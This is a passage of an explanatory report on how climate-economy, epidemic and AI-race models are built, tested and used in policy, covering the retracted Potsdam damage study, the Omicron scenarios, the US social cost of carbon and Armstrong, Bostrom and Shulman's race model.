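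Modellers often respond to uncertainty with a Monte Carlo simulation, in which they vary the uncertain numbers together by drawing each from a probability distribution, as in the 3,000 runs of CovidSim. Pindyck argues that this achieves nothing if nobody knows the right distribution. He took three plausible distributions for future warming, gave them the same mean and variance, and still got very different answers for how much society should pay to avoid the warming.

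The formula may be wrong as well. Suppose a modeller lets the DICE coefficient vary by a third in either direction. The loss at 6 degrees then ranges from about 8 to 17 percent. The cubic curve matches DICE at 3 degrees, but its 25 percent loss at 6 degrees falls outside this range because the range only covers uncertainty about the coefficient.

Pindyck would instead ask experts how likely large losses are. In his illustration, they give a 20 percent chance of losing 10 percent of output in 50 years, a 10 percent chance of losing 30 percent and a 5 percent chance of losing half, for an expected loss of 7.5 percent. The analyst then divides the discounted benefit of avoiding these outcomes by the emissions cuts needed to avoid them. This gives a rough social cost of carbon through a method anyone can follow.

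### The replies

Gilbert Metcalf and James Stock, two American economists, answered from the regulator's point of view. An agency weighing the costs and benefits of a fuel-economy rule has to value the carbon saved, because leaving it out amounts to valuing it at zero. In *Integrated Assessment Models and the Social Cost of Carbon* (2017), Metcalf and Stock therefore want a regular process to revise the official figure as research improves. In *The role of integrated assessment models in climate policy* (2015), they had compared the models with five alternatives, including expert judgement, and judged the models the best tool available. One of their criteria was whether a court would find the resulting number arbitrary.

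Weyant defends the models by arguing that most of the uncertainty comes from incomplete science and would remain whatever model was used. Barrage and Nordhaus concede that reliable long-run damage estimates have proved "extremely difficult" to provide but call such estimates indispensable for sensible decisions. Nordhaus has posted DICE on his website, so critics can try a different discount rate and see how it affects the results.

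Pindyck's claim that the choice of model hardly matters doesn't hold up well. Metcalf and Stock describe the official American calculation, which ran three models 150,000 times in total for each of three discount rates. Cutting the rate from 5 to 3 percent nearly quadrupled the social cost of carbon, but results also differed strikingly between models. A 2009 report by the US National Research Council, which they cite, shows the two influences side by side, in dollars per tonne:

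| Discount rate | Lower damage | Higher damage |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 percent | 10 | 100 |
| 3 percent | 3 | 30 |
| 4.5 percent | 1 | 10 |

The discount rate and the damage assumption each change the answer by a factor of ten. The claim that only the discount rate matters is therefore wrong, but this doesn't make the models more credible, because the damage assumption is the one Pindyck considers baseless.

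"Out of thin air" is too strong for the 2023 damage function between 1 and 4 degrees, because most of that part comes from published studies. Pindyck is right about temperatures above 4 degrees, and Barrage and Nordhaus more or less agree. Pindyck was too pessimistic about climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. He expected it to remain largely unknown for the foreseeable future, but in 2021 the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, narrowed its likely range from 1.5–4.5 degrees to 2.5–4 degrees. A probability distribution makes sense for a quantity like this, which physics and measurements constrain.

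Pindyck's own alternative, a later survey of experts, had some of the same trouble. The experts' answers implied an average social cost of carbon of about 200 dollars a tonne or more, but only 80 to 100 dollars once he removed outliers and kept the experts who were most confident. The survey is easier to understand than DICE, but the analyst's choice of which answers to include can still halve the estimate.

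Weyant is right that a simpler method wouldn't remove the ignorance, but Pindyck's complaint was that a complicated model hides it. Modellers can remedy that through how they report their results. The American group published results for three discount rates and a fourth figure for unusually bad outcomes, which is some defence against the charge of false precision. The results still support a positive price on carbon much better than they support any particular price. The same caution applies to the "optimal" amount of warming, which fell significantly between the 2016 and 2023 versions of DICE because Nordhaus and Barrage changed the inputs and parts of the model.

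### The damage estimate that central banks adopted

Economists have tried to base damage functions on better evidence by comparing growth in hotter and cooler years in the same place. Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) published a prominent example in *Nature* on 17 April 2024. They used data on regions within countries, about 20 per country, and allowed a year's weather to affect growth for up to ten years afterwards. They estimated that by mid-century world income would be 19 percent lower than without climate change, whatever happened to emissions. With high emissions, they estimated a loss of about 62 percent by 2100.

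These losses were about three times as large as earlier estimates. According to the Daily Herald's *This climate study made a big error*, one of *Nature*'s reviewers found the paper "fairly convincing" but had trouble believing results so large. The reviewer approved it after an exchange with the authors.

Less than seven months after the estimate was published, the Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a group of central banks and financial supervisors, built it into the long-term scenarios that financial institutions use to examine their exposure to climate risk. NGFS (2024) reported that projected losses in 2050 had risen from between 2 and 5 percent of world output to between 7 and 15 percent, depending on the scenario. The network attributed most of the increase in damage from gradual warming to the lasting effects of weather shocks. It warned that uncertainty was wide and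 that the scenarios left out risks such as tipping points, but credited the new damage function with greater "robustness".

Some outside critics thought the figures were still too low. In *New NGFS scenarios represent progress on climate risk implications for financial institutions*, Carbon Tracker welcomed the increase but objected that the scenarios still assumed strong economic growth despite high warming.

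In August 2025, Tom Bearpark, Dylan Hogan and Solomon Hsiang published a critique in *Nature*. They had re-run the analysis leaving out one country at a time. Removing almost any country barely changed the result, but removing Uzbekistan cut the loss in 2050 from 19 to 6 percent and the loss in 2100 from 62 to 23 percent.

The data showed Uzbekistan's economy shrinking by almost 90 percent in 2000, and some of its regions growing by more than 90 percent in 2010. In 40 years of World Bank figures, the country's annual growth stays between -0.2 and 7.7 percent. PIK's *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* (2025) traces the 2000 fall to a currency conversion error. The figures for 1995 to 1999 used market exchange rates instead of rates adjusted for local prices. The figures from 2000 onwards came from another source, so the economy appeared to collapse between 1999 and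 2000.

A week later, Christof Schötz, of the Technical University of Munich and PIK itself, published a different objection in *Spatial correlation in economic analysis of climate change* (2025). Dividing each country into 20 regions gives 20 times as many observations, but much less than 20 times the information if growth in those regions rises and falls together. Schötz found an average correlation of 0.65 between regions of the same country in the part of growth that the statistical model left unexplained. With that correlation, 20 regions provide about as much information about a country's average growth as one and a half independent regions would.

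Kotz, Levermann and Wenz treated regions as independent, which made their uncertainty ranges too narrow. With those ranges, they could distinguish the effects of high and low emissions from 2049 onward. When Schötz allowed for correlation between regions of the same country, that date moved beyond 2100. Standard model-selection methods then tended to favour leaving out most or all of the climate variables.

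### What the revised estimates show

The Potsdam researchers accepted most of the criticism and posted a revised analysis that August. They corrected the Uzbek data, dropped growth figures that spanned two data sources, added a control for economic trends and allowed for correlation between regions up to 500 kilometres apart. Their central estimate for mid-century fell only from 19 to 17 percent, but the likely range widened from 11–29 percent to 6–31 percent. The Independent reported that the chance that damage by mid-century would outweigh the cost of action fell from 99 to 91 percent.

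*Nature* considered these changes too large for a correction. The authors retracted the paper on 3 December 2025. PIK's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025) said they would submit a new version for review.

The revision has not settled the dispute. Hsiang objected that the authors had changed the method as well as the data and ended up near their original answer. The objection is fair because they introduced the new trend control and the corrected data together, after learning how fragile the first result was, so readers can't attribute the recovery from 6 to 17 percent to better data alone.

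Schötz told Retraction Watch (2025) that the revision still missed strong correlations between distant regions of the same economic zone. The authors replied that correlation faded with distance. Schötz's figures for the original model suggest that both statements could be true. Regions more than 1,000 kilometres apart had an average correlation of 0.66 if they were in the same country and about zero if they were not, so an average over all distant pairs would be low despite the strong correlation within countries. These figures don't prove that the revised model has the same fault, but a cut-off at 500 kilometres looks hard to justify for countries as large as Russia or China.

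NGFS, the network of central banks, had told users that the revision had "limited impacts on results" before any reviewer had approved it. On the day of the retraction, NGFS (2025) asked users to bear the retraction in mind but left the scenarios in place. It promised a scientific advisory committee and a new method for the next long-term scenarios at the end of 2026. Its publication list shows no new long-term scenarios between April and mid-October 2026.

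The retraction is no evidence that climate damage is small. An estimate may not differ reliably from zero because the data are poor, and other methods still find substantial losses. *Climate damage projections beyond annual temperature* estimates that 3 degrees of warming would reduce world output by 10 percent, with a range of 5.1 to 14.9 percent, compared with a world that warms no further. That is three times the DICE figure. A bank could reasonably use a 15 percent loss in a stress test, but it would have little basis for treating 15 percent as the expected loss.

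Bearpark, Hogan and Hsiang found the error with a simple sensitivity analysis, which the original authors, the reviewers or the central banks could have run before anyone used the number. The analysis was possible because Kotz and colleagues had published their data and code. It still took almost 16 months to find the error, more than twice as long as the central banks had taken to adopt the estimate.

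### Solar power

Detailed process models have a longer record to check, and their worst error was on the cost of solar power. For *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (2022), Rupert Way and colleagues at Oxford collected 2,905 projections from integrated assessment models of how fast the cost of solar installations would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projection was 2.6 percent a year and the highest was below 6 percent, but the cost actually fell by about 15 percent a year. Over ten years, the average projection would leave the cost at 77 percent of its original level, while the actual rate would leave it at about 20 percent.

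The models also underestimated solar power's growth, as did the International Energy Agency, which uses a similar kind of energy model for its yearly outlook. For years its main scenarios showed annual solar installations levelling off, but installations kept rising.

None of the 2,905 projections had solar costs falling even half as fast as they did, including those that assumed strong climate policies. This weakens the defence that the projections were based on stated policies and that governments then did more than expected, although German subsidies and Chinese factories certainly helped to bring costs down. Many modellers had set a minimum cost for solar or limited how much of it an electricity grid could take. These cautious engineering assumptions made cutting emissions look more expensive than it was.

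The error can also spread to cost-benefit models. Barrage and Nordhaus use detailed process models to set the cost of eliminating the last emissions in DICE at 515 dollars per tonne of carbon dioxide in 2050, which they acknowledge is high compared with some other estimates. If the process models are still too pessimistic about clean technology, the emissions cuts that DICE calculates as optimal will be too slow, even if its damage function is perfect.

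### Carbon removal

Most scenarios that met strict climate targets relied on removing carbon dioxide from the air later in the century. *Betting on negative emissions* (2014), by Sabine Fuss and colleagues, reported that in 101 of the 116 scenarios from the IPCC's 2014 report that were likely to keep warming below 2°C, the world eventually removed more carbon dioxide than it emitted. The main method was to grow plants, burn them for energy and bury the carbon dioxide released.

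Discounting helps to explain why the models rely on removing carbon later. Many detailed models minimize total cost over the century at a discount rate of around 5 percent. At that rate, a dollar spent in 50 years counts for less than 9 cents today, so removing a tonne then looks cheaper than avoiding a tonne now unless removal costs more than 11 times as much. In 2019, Johannes Emmerling and colleagues lowered the rate from 5 to 2 percent in one such model, and the extra early emissions that had to be removed later fell from 46 to 16 percent of the total carbon budget.

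Removal on that scale has barely begun. By 2024, people were removing about 2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, nearly all of it by planting and managing forests. Newer methods, including burning plants and capturing the carbon, removed just over 1 million tonnes. This slow start makes the scenarios less plausible but does not refute them, because most need the largest removals after 2050.

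Defenders of the scenarios say they are meant to show what meeting a target would require, not to predict whether it will happen. That is correct, and in 2018 Arnulf Grubler and colleagues published a scenario that limited warming to 1.5 degrees without burning plants in this way, by assuming much lower energy demand. But a minister who saw only the emissions curves could conclude that the 2-degree target was still easy to meet, when most of the curves depended on an industry that did not exist.

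### Very high emissions

Climate scientists have argued about a scenario called RCP8.5. Its designers meant it to represent the high end of published projections, with a roughly fivefold increase in coal use by 2100 and warming of 4 to 5 degrees. Many researchers studying the effects of climate change described it as "business as usual", and readers took it for the likely future without new policies.

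Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in *Nature* in 2020 that it was misleading to label the high-emissions scenario RCP8.5 "business as usual", because coal use was no longer growing as the scenario required and clean energy had become cheap. Christopher Schwalm and colleagues replied the same year that total emissions from 2005 to 2020 had matched RCP8.5 to within 1 percent. That match is weak evidence that emissions will follow RCP8.5 to 2100, because the main scenarios barely differ in their first 15 years. Schwalm and colleagues' better argument was that warming soils and forests may release more carbon than most models include, which could lead to high greenhouse gas concentrations even without the growth in coal use.

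Detlef van Vuuren's group, which designed the newest scenarios for climate models, has largely sided with the critics. Its highest scenario has lower emissions than the previous highest one, which the group now considers implausible given cheaper renewables, climate policies and recent emissions.

The dispute also affects damage estimates. In *Too Big to Fail*, Pielke (2025) pointed out that Kotz, Levermann and Wenz had used RCP8.5 for their high-emissions results. The 62 percent loss in 2100 therefore combined faulty data with an improbable amount of warming. The objection about warming does not apply to the mid-century figure of 19 percent, because warming up to 2050 depends much less on the choice of scenario.

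RCP8.5 can still be a useful stress test for a sea wall or a power grid, where planners need to know what happens if things go very badly. In a cost-benefit analysis of a climate policy, it makes the outcome without the policy look worse than it probably would be.

### Hindcasts and model comparisons

Energy modellers test their models against the past with hindcasts. They start a model in an earlier year, give it the population, income and fuel prices that followed, and compare its output with what people built and burned. Evelina Trutnevyte did something similar for British electricity from 1990 to 2014, using a model that looks for the cheapest system. The real system cost 9 to 23 percent more than the cheapest one the model found, depending on the assumptions. A model that assumes governments and companies only minimise costs will miss some of their choices.

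In any test on old data, the modeller knows what happened, and may have included solar power in detail only because it later became important. Giving the model the true incomes and fuel prices also removes much of the uncertainty that a real forecaster faces.

Researchers more often compare models with each other. They agree on a set of scenarios, run them through a dozen or more models and publish the range of results. The practice is as old as the field. NBER's *Integrated Assessment Models of Climate Change* mentions a careful comparison of energy models in the 1970s. These comparisons are good for finding out why models disagree. If one model's cost estimate for a climate target is twice as high as the others', researchers can trace the difference to, say, the price of nuclear power.

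Agreement among models is hard to interpret because the models may share inputs. Its weight as evidence depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the agreement is if the claim is true than if it is false. If ten teams all take their solar costs from the same pessimistic source, their models will agree that solar power stays marginal whether or not it does. The likelihood ratio is then close to 1, and the agreement should hardly change anyone's mind. The 2,905 solar projections came from many teams, and all of them were wrong in the same direction.

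Combining models worked better for forecasting Covid-19 deaths, where the forecasters' errors partly cancelled out, as researchers confirmed by comparing the forecasts with weekly death counts. Climate economists can't yet check their estimates of damage in 2100 this way. Ten models of an AI race that all recommend the same regulation would have a similar problem if each modeller had assumed, without data, the same chance of disaster and the same delay from taking precautions.

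## How governments used and misused epidemic and climate models

Officials can misuse a model that has passed every technical check, for instance by misreading its output or asking the modellers for the wrong scenarios. Later reviews by inquiries, courts and the modellers show how this happened in British and American cases from 2001 onwards.

### The foot-and-mouth cull of 2001

Foot-and-mouth disease infects cattle, sheep and pigs, and a country that has it loses export markets. By the time British vets identified the disease in February 2001, dealers had already spread it through sheep markets. The epidemic reached 2,026 outbreaks, according to Michael Thrusfield's *Veterinary epidemiology in disease-control policy-making*.

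The traditional response is to slaughter infected animals and any that may have been in contact with them. In late March the government added the contiguous cull, which also killed all susceptible animals on farms next to an infected one, with a target of 48 hours. Kahn (2009), in *Modeling disease spread*, blames the rise of an ad hoc group of mathematical modellers on the agriculture ministry's slow start with the traditional method. The government asked the group to help set policy.

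One team in the group, from Imperial College, fitted a transmission model to data from the epidemic's first weeks, accounting for how a ban on moving animals had changed contact between farms. According to The Scientist's *Mathematical predictions for foot and mouth disease*, the team found that the best way to slow the epidemic was to slaughter sick animals within 24 hours and then cull livestock in a ring around them. Officials turned this comparison of strategies into a general rule, which left local vets little room to spare a herd separated from the infected farm by a hill or river. In late April, ministers relaxed the rule for some cattle and rare breeds.

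Officially, about 6.5 million animals were slaughtered during the whole epidemic. More than 2 million of them were slaughtered for welfare reasons, mostly because the movement ban had left them without food or space. Kahn's figure of nearly six million deaths from the contiguous cull alone is therefore far too high.

The Imperial team argued in *Nature* in October 2001 that culling beyond the infected farms was essential. Kitching, Thrusfield and Taylor (2006), in *Use and abuse of mathematical models*, complained of a culling policy "driven by unvalidated predictive models". Mansley, Donaldson and colleagues, in *Destructive tension*, argue that traditional slaughter and the movement ban had already brought the spread under control seven days before the contiguous cull began. If they are right, the cull can't have turned the epidemic around, though it may still have shortened it. Nobody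 observed the British epidemic without the cull, so each side relies on its own reconstruction of what would have happened.

Other modellers, some of whom had advised in 2001, later tested their type of model farm by farm. In *Accuracy of models for the 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic*, Tildesley, Deardon and colleagues (2008) found that it predicted which farms would report infection with an accuracy of only 5 to 15 percent. Two runs of the same model agreed about as poorly, so they attributed the low score to chance and concluded that the model represented the spread of the disease reliably. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that the models bore no relation to the epidemic, but much weaker support for the cull. The data come from an epidemic in which the cull took place, and the test was published seven years after the decision, too late to justify it.

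### The Omicron scenarios of December 2021

In mid-December 2021, British ministers had to decide whether England needed more than "Plan B", a set of mild measures such as masks and working from home. Infections with Omicron, a new variant of the Covid-19 virus, were doubling about every two days. The government was advised by a committee of scientists called SAGE, which had a modelling subgroup called SPI-M-O. England almost certainly had hundreds of thousands of new Omicron infections a day, according to the minutes of the *Ninety-ninth SAGE meeting on COVID-19, 16 December 2021* (2021).

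SPI-M-O compared the work of several university teams. The teams projected that if the government kept to Plan B, daily hospital admissions would peak at 3,000 to 10,000 and daily deaths at 600 to 6,000. The ranges were wide because nobody yet knew how severe Omicron was or how well boosters would work against it.

The policy options in the scenarios were mostly about when to impose restrictions and for how long. In one set, which SPI-M-O described that December, the University of Warwick modelled a return to tighter rules starting on 28 December or 1 January and ending on 15 January, 28 January or 28 March. Warwick also modelled people voluntarily reducing their mixing by half as much as they would under the tighter rules. SPI-M-O labelled this scenario "illustrative only" because the group couldn't predict behaviour.

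Fraser Nelson, then editor of *The Spectator*, asked on Twitter why the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine had not modelled a much milder Omicron. Graham Medley, who chaired SPI-M-O, replied that "we generally model what we are asked to model" and that decision-makers were mainly interested in situations that called for a decision. But ministers also need to know how likely it is that no action is necessary, and they can't learn that from scenarios that leave out mild outcomes. In evidence to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, reported by openDemocracy, Medley complained that the government would not tell the modellers which policies it was considering or what result it would count as a success, and said that "we cannot make a policy-neutral model".

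Officials had considered milder disease to some extent. A Cabinet Office briefing from about 17 December, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), plotted hospital admissions with Omicron at 100, 50 and 10 percent of the severity of Delta, the previous variant. According to the briefing, halving the severity would delay a given number of admissions by only one doubling time, or two days. This is correct while infections are still growing, and even a tenfold reduction would delay admissions by only about a week. But for the same number of infections, halving the severity also halves the peak in admissions, and the briefing's range for deaths did not account for this effect.

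The briefing stated that keeping to Plan B "would mean" 600 to 6,000 deaths a day and listed the uncertain assumptions further down the page. Several newspapers put the 6,000 figure in their headlines. The chairs of the modelling group wrote a statement on what readers could and could not infer from the scenarios (SPI-M-O, 2021). They dated it 19 December, but the government published it on 23 December, after ministers had decided against new restrictions before Christmas.

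England kept to Plan B until late January, as the scenario had assumed, but daily deaths peaked at fewer than 300 and daily admissions at fewer than 2,500, both below the projected range. A change of policy therefore doesn't explain the overestimate. One cause was severity. A January paper from the modelling group, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025), found that Omicron led to fewer severe outcomes than Delta and that boosters strongly protected older people. Behaviour was probably another cause. The December briefing already showed London Underground journeys down 26 percent in a week, but it described a large enough "behavioural shock" as unlikely.

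Nelson's later claim that Britain had nearly locked down on the strength of scenarios that even the modellers may not have believed goes further than the evidence. On 22 December SPI-M-O (2021) had early estimates of severity from South Africa, Scotland and England, but few older people had yet been hospitalised with Omicron, so it had good reason to call precise estimates extremely difficult. Medley told Nelson that the modellers had made sure the people they were talking to understood, but most of the people who read the numbers had never talked to a modeller.

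### The US social cost of carbon, 2010 to 2026

In 2008 a federal appeals court in California rejected a fuel-economy rule that had in effect assigned no value to the carbon emissions it would prevent. Barack Obama's administration then set up a working group, which published its first full set of values for the social cost of carbon in 2010. Each president since has changed the figure or how agencies use it. The table gives the main values for a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020.

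| Administration | Whose damage counts | Discount rate | Dollars per tonne |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obama, 2010 | The world's | 3% | 26 |
| Obama, 2016 | The world's | 3% | 42 |
| Trump, first term | The United States' | 3% | 7 |
| Trump, first term | The United States' | 7% | 1 |
| Biden, 2021 | The world's | 3% | 51 |
| Biden, 2023 | The world's | 2% | 190 |
| Trump, from 2025 | – | – | no general figure |

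The two Obama figures are in 2007 dollars and the others roughly in 2020 dollars. Biden's 51 dollars is Obama's 42 adjusted for inflation. Donald Trump's first administration used the same three climate-economy models but counted only damage within the United States, which divided the figure by about seven. Raising the discount rate from 3 to 7 percent divided it by about seven again. These two changes lowered the value from about 50 dollars to 1 without any new finding about the climate.

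The increase to 190 dollars in 2023 was partly scientific, because the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had replaced the old models. At a discount rate of 2.5 percent, the old models gave 76 dollars and the new ones 120, so changing the models raised the estimate by a factor of about 1.6. The remaining factor of 2.4 came from cutting the rate from 3 to 2.5 percent in the old models and from 2.5 to 2 percent in the new ones. This split is approximate because the new rates also decline over time. Only the increase from 26 to 42 dollars under Obama came entirely from updating the models.

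The social cost of carbon depends on whether damage abroad is counted and on the discount rate, and both choices are open to argument. Supporters of counting only domestic damage say that a government answers to its own citizens, and a 7 percent discount rate reflects what private investment earns. But a country that ignores the harm it does abroad can hardly ask others to count the harm they do to it, and if every country does this, all of them cut emissions too little. At 7 percent, 100 dollars of damage a century from now counts for only about 12 cents today. Official documents listed several discount rates, but politicians and reporters usually quoted only one number as the social cost of carbon, so a change in what officials thought they owed to foreigners and future generations could look like a change in the science.

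The low values helped Trump's first administration justify dropping climate rules. In 2017 the US National Academies warned that the existing models could not produce a sound domestic estimate, partly because damage abroad also affects Americans through trade and migration. In 2020 a federal court in California struck down the repeal of a rule on methane leaks, in part because the government had counted only domestic harm. When Republican-led states challenged Biden's figures, two appeals courts dismissed their cases because the states had not shown that the figures themselves had injured them.

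In January 2025 Trump disbanded the working group again and withdrew its estimates. That May the White House budget office told agencies to put a money value on greenhouse gas emissions only where a law plainly requires it. In February 2026 the EPA revoked its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, which was the legal basis for its vehicle emission standards. Opponents sued. No statute fixes a social cost of carbon, so a later president could restore one by order. The 2008 ruling is still precedent in the western states that the court covers, so an agency that treats the harm from emissions as zero may have to defend that choice there.

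### The UK Covid-19 Inquiry

The British government announced England's second lockdown on 31 October 2020. That autumn, officials had drafted several "reasonable worst-case scenarios", which describe the worst that could realistically happen if nobody took countermeasures. Ministers used these scenarios to justify the lockdown in public, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's November 2025 report on political decisions, *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*. When the epidemic then turned out differently, newspapers and some politicians attacked the modellers for a failed prediction.

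The Inquiry concluded that ministers had failed to grasp the difference between forecasts and scenarios. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, wrote in his diary in July 2020 that Prime Minister Boris Johnson "struggled with the whole concept of doubling times". The Inquiry recommended training for decision-makers, but training ministers in science would not solve some of the other problems it heard about. Departments swamped SPI-M-O with requests for very specific scenarios, sometimes more detailed than the data could support. But John Edmunds, a member of the group, testified that in early March 2020 it was slow to model lockdowns in detail because he was not sure that such radical measures were politically acceptable.

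Leon Danon, another member, said that modellers from Imperial College and the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine dominated the group, and that this made its advice less robust. The government had no economic counterpart to SAGE, although ministers were weighing illness against jobs and schooling. Ministers still said they were "following the science", or used a similar phrase, at 15 of the 30 government press conferences between 17 March and 17 April 2020. The Inquiry found that the phrase obscured ministers' responsibility for their decisions.

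The Inquiry itself then had trouble with a model. Its *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* says that the first lockdown should have come a week earlier and that "modelling shows" this would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July 2020. The figure comes from a 2021 paper by Edward Knock and colleagues at Imperial College, who estimated that a lockdown on 16 March would have cut first-wave deaths from 48,600 to 25,600. Their 95 percent range for the lower number was 15,900 to 38,400, so the earlier lockdown could have saved between about 10,000 and 33,000 lives.

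The wording became firmer as news outlets repeated the figure. Dawn's *UK Covid probe faults ‘lack of urgency’ for ‘thousands of deaths’* (2025) quotes a passage of the report that includes the hedge "the evidence suggests". BBC News' *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* states that the delay "led to 23,000 more deaths".

Two Oxford academics, Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, objected that the Inquiry had presented speculative modelling as settled fact, according to GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*. In February 2026, Ed Humpherson of the statistics regulator warned in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* that the summary risked misleading readers about what the 23,000 figure referred to. The Inquiry's secretary, Ben Connah, replied in *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson* that the regulator was not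 questioning the Inquiry's conclusions, including those on the timing of lockdowns.

Locking down earlier in a fast-growing epidemic almost certainly saves lives in that wave, whichever model is used, but the number of lives saved is much less certain. *Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2023) estimates that locking down a week earlier would have cut deaths by 48 percent over the period up to the end of November 2020, not 1 July. Ferguson assumed the epidemic was doubling about every four days. At that rate a week's delay would multiply infections by 3.4, which suggests a cut in deaths of about 70 percent. He attributes the smaller figure to a slightly faster autumn wave, but that can't explain an estimate that stops in July. A possible explanation is that people were already avoiding each other after the government's advice of 16 March, though nobody knows how far they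 would have gone without a legal order.

### Four kinds of misuse

**Reading a projection as a forecast** is the most common of these failures. It happened with the worst-case scenarios of autumn 2020 and again with Omicron. It can also happen with estimates about the past, such as the 23,000 deaths, when a writer drops the "if" from a claim about what would have happened. The conditions usually get lost because people shorten the claim as they repeat it, not because anyone lies.

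Letting the client choose the scenarios can bias advice even when the modellers make no mistakes. In December 2021 the choice favoured scenarios that called for action. In March 2020 modellers tried to guess what ministers would accept, and so neglected the drastic policy that the government soon adopted. Checking the code would not reveal either problem, because the missing scenarios were never in it.

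**Hiding value judgements in parameters** makes a political choice look like a technical one. In climate models, for example, the discount rate sets how much weight future harm gets. Foot-and-mouth modellers also had to choose what to minimise, since the policy that ends an epidemic soonest may not kill the fewest animals.

One model can crowd out other expertise when governments consult too narrow a range of advisers. Vets who knew the farms had too little say during the 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic, as did economists during the Covid pandemic in 2020. Adding another team of epidemic modellers in 2020 would not have made up for the lack of economic advice.

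Governments can also make the opposite mistake and set good analysis aside. On 28 January 2020 Ferguson sent England's chief medical officer an estimate, based on passenger numbers, that more infected travellers would reach Britain from Beijing and Shanghai than from Hubei, the province where the outbreak began. Until 7 February, Britain tested travellers from Wuhan but not those from the rest of China. On 21 February Ferguson urged the government to act as if the virus was already spreading in Britain until surveillance showed otherwise. Health officials began testing samples from a network of hospitals and family doctors four days later, but the government's action plan of 3 March still described local spread as only a possibility.

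Officials had to ration scarce tests in the middle of winter. But the shortage was also a reason to distrust the low case count, and officials could have planned for local spread without more tests. Ferguson is judging his own advice here, though later hospital records support him. He calculates that the data available on 11 March missed more than 90 percent of the Covid-19 patients in hospital, and that the epidemic was therefore about two weeks further along than it appeared from those data.

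## Mathematical theory of AI races

Theorists of AI races have no outcomes to test their models against, but a reader can check whether a conclusion follows from its assumptions and whether it holds when another theorist changes one of those assumptions. Enough models now exist to do the second check on several policy questions.

### The original race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets up a model that several later ones build on. In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' safety levels don't affect this probability, because only the winner's AI can cause a disaster.

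A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If another team's AI succeeds, the first team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it finds losing as bad as a disaster.

Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score, so µ is the spread of capability relative to the most a team can gain by dropping precautions. At µ = 2, the strongest possible team can stay completely safe and still beat any team in the weaker half, even one that takes no precautions. At µ = 1, the strongest possible team scores 0 if it stays completely safe, and it loses to almost any team that drops all precautions.

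Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All the teams face the same choice and pick the same s, so each wins with probability 1/n. Now let one team lower its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s to the team and a rival's win is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is se and the expected gain is εse/µ. The cost arises in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which have probability 1/n. In those cases its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster by ε, so the expected cost is ε/n. In equilibrium the gain and the cost are equal:

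se/µ = 1/n, which gives s = µ/(en)

If this value is greater than 1, the teams choose complete safety. Otherwise, safety rises with µ and falls as the number of teams or their enmity grows.

Armstrong and colleagues then let each team know its own capability but not its rivals'. With two teams and an enmity of 1, each team's equilibrium safety is half its capability, up to the maximum of 1, so the weakest teams are the least safe. The stronger team wins, and its capability averages two thirds of µ, so its safety averages one third of µ.

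In the last version every team knows every capability. The leader now has to worry only about the runner-up, and it sets its safety equal to the gap between them divided by e. If the gap is small, the leader takes hardly any precautions. These are the resulting probabilities of disaster for two teams at an enmity of 1:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
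|---|---|---|---|
| **µ = 2** | 0 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| **µ = 1** | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The average gap between two teams is also one third of µ, so the last two columns agree at µ = 1. At µ = 2 some gaps are larger than 1, but safety can't go above 1, so the leader's average safety is 0.58 instead of 0.67.

Armstrong and colleagues concluded that information about capabilities is dangerous. The table supports this most clearly for the first column, in which teams don't know even their own capability. In 2013 they defended that case on the grounds that organisations knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. The case is a much poorer description of a company that now tests and sells powerful models. The practical choice is between the other two columns, and which has the lower risk depends on enmity. With an enmity of 0.5 and µ = 1, the formulas give a risk of 0.56 when each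 team knows only its own capability and 0.42 when every team knows all teams' capabilities, so publishing capabilities makes the race safer in this case. Armstrong and colleagues noted this reversal themselves.

Adding teams usually raises the risk. With five teams instead of two, at µ = 2 and an enmity of 1, the three risks in the top row become 0.60, 0.67 and 0.67. But adding teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and µ is high. At µ = 5 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3 percent to 1.3 percent, because only weak teams take risks in that setting and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

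Nobody has measured µ. Halving it raises the risk from 0 to 50 percent in the first column and doubles the risk in the second. Measuring it would require comparing, on one scale, the gap between competitors' capabilities and the ground a company would gain by dropping every precaution. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which uses the same capability range, interprets a higher µ as meaning that firms probably give up a smaller share of their score to reach a given level of safety. On that reading, research that reduces the share they give up lowers the risk in all three versions of the model. The percentages don't indicate how large the real danger is.

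### When a lead doesn't guarantee victory

In Armstrong's model the highest score always wins, however small the lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, kept most of the model but made victory uncertain. They consider two states and give each a chance of winning that depends on its lead, meaning its own score minus its rival's:

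chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead))

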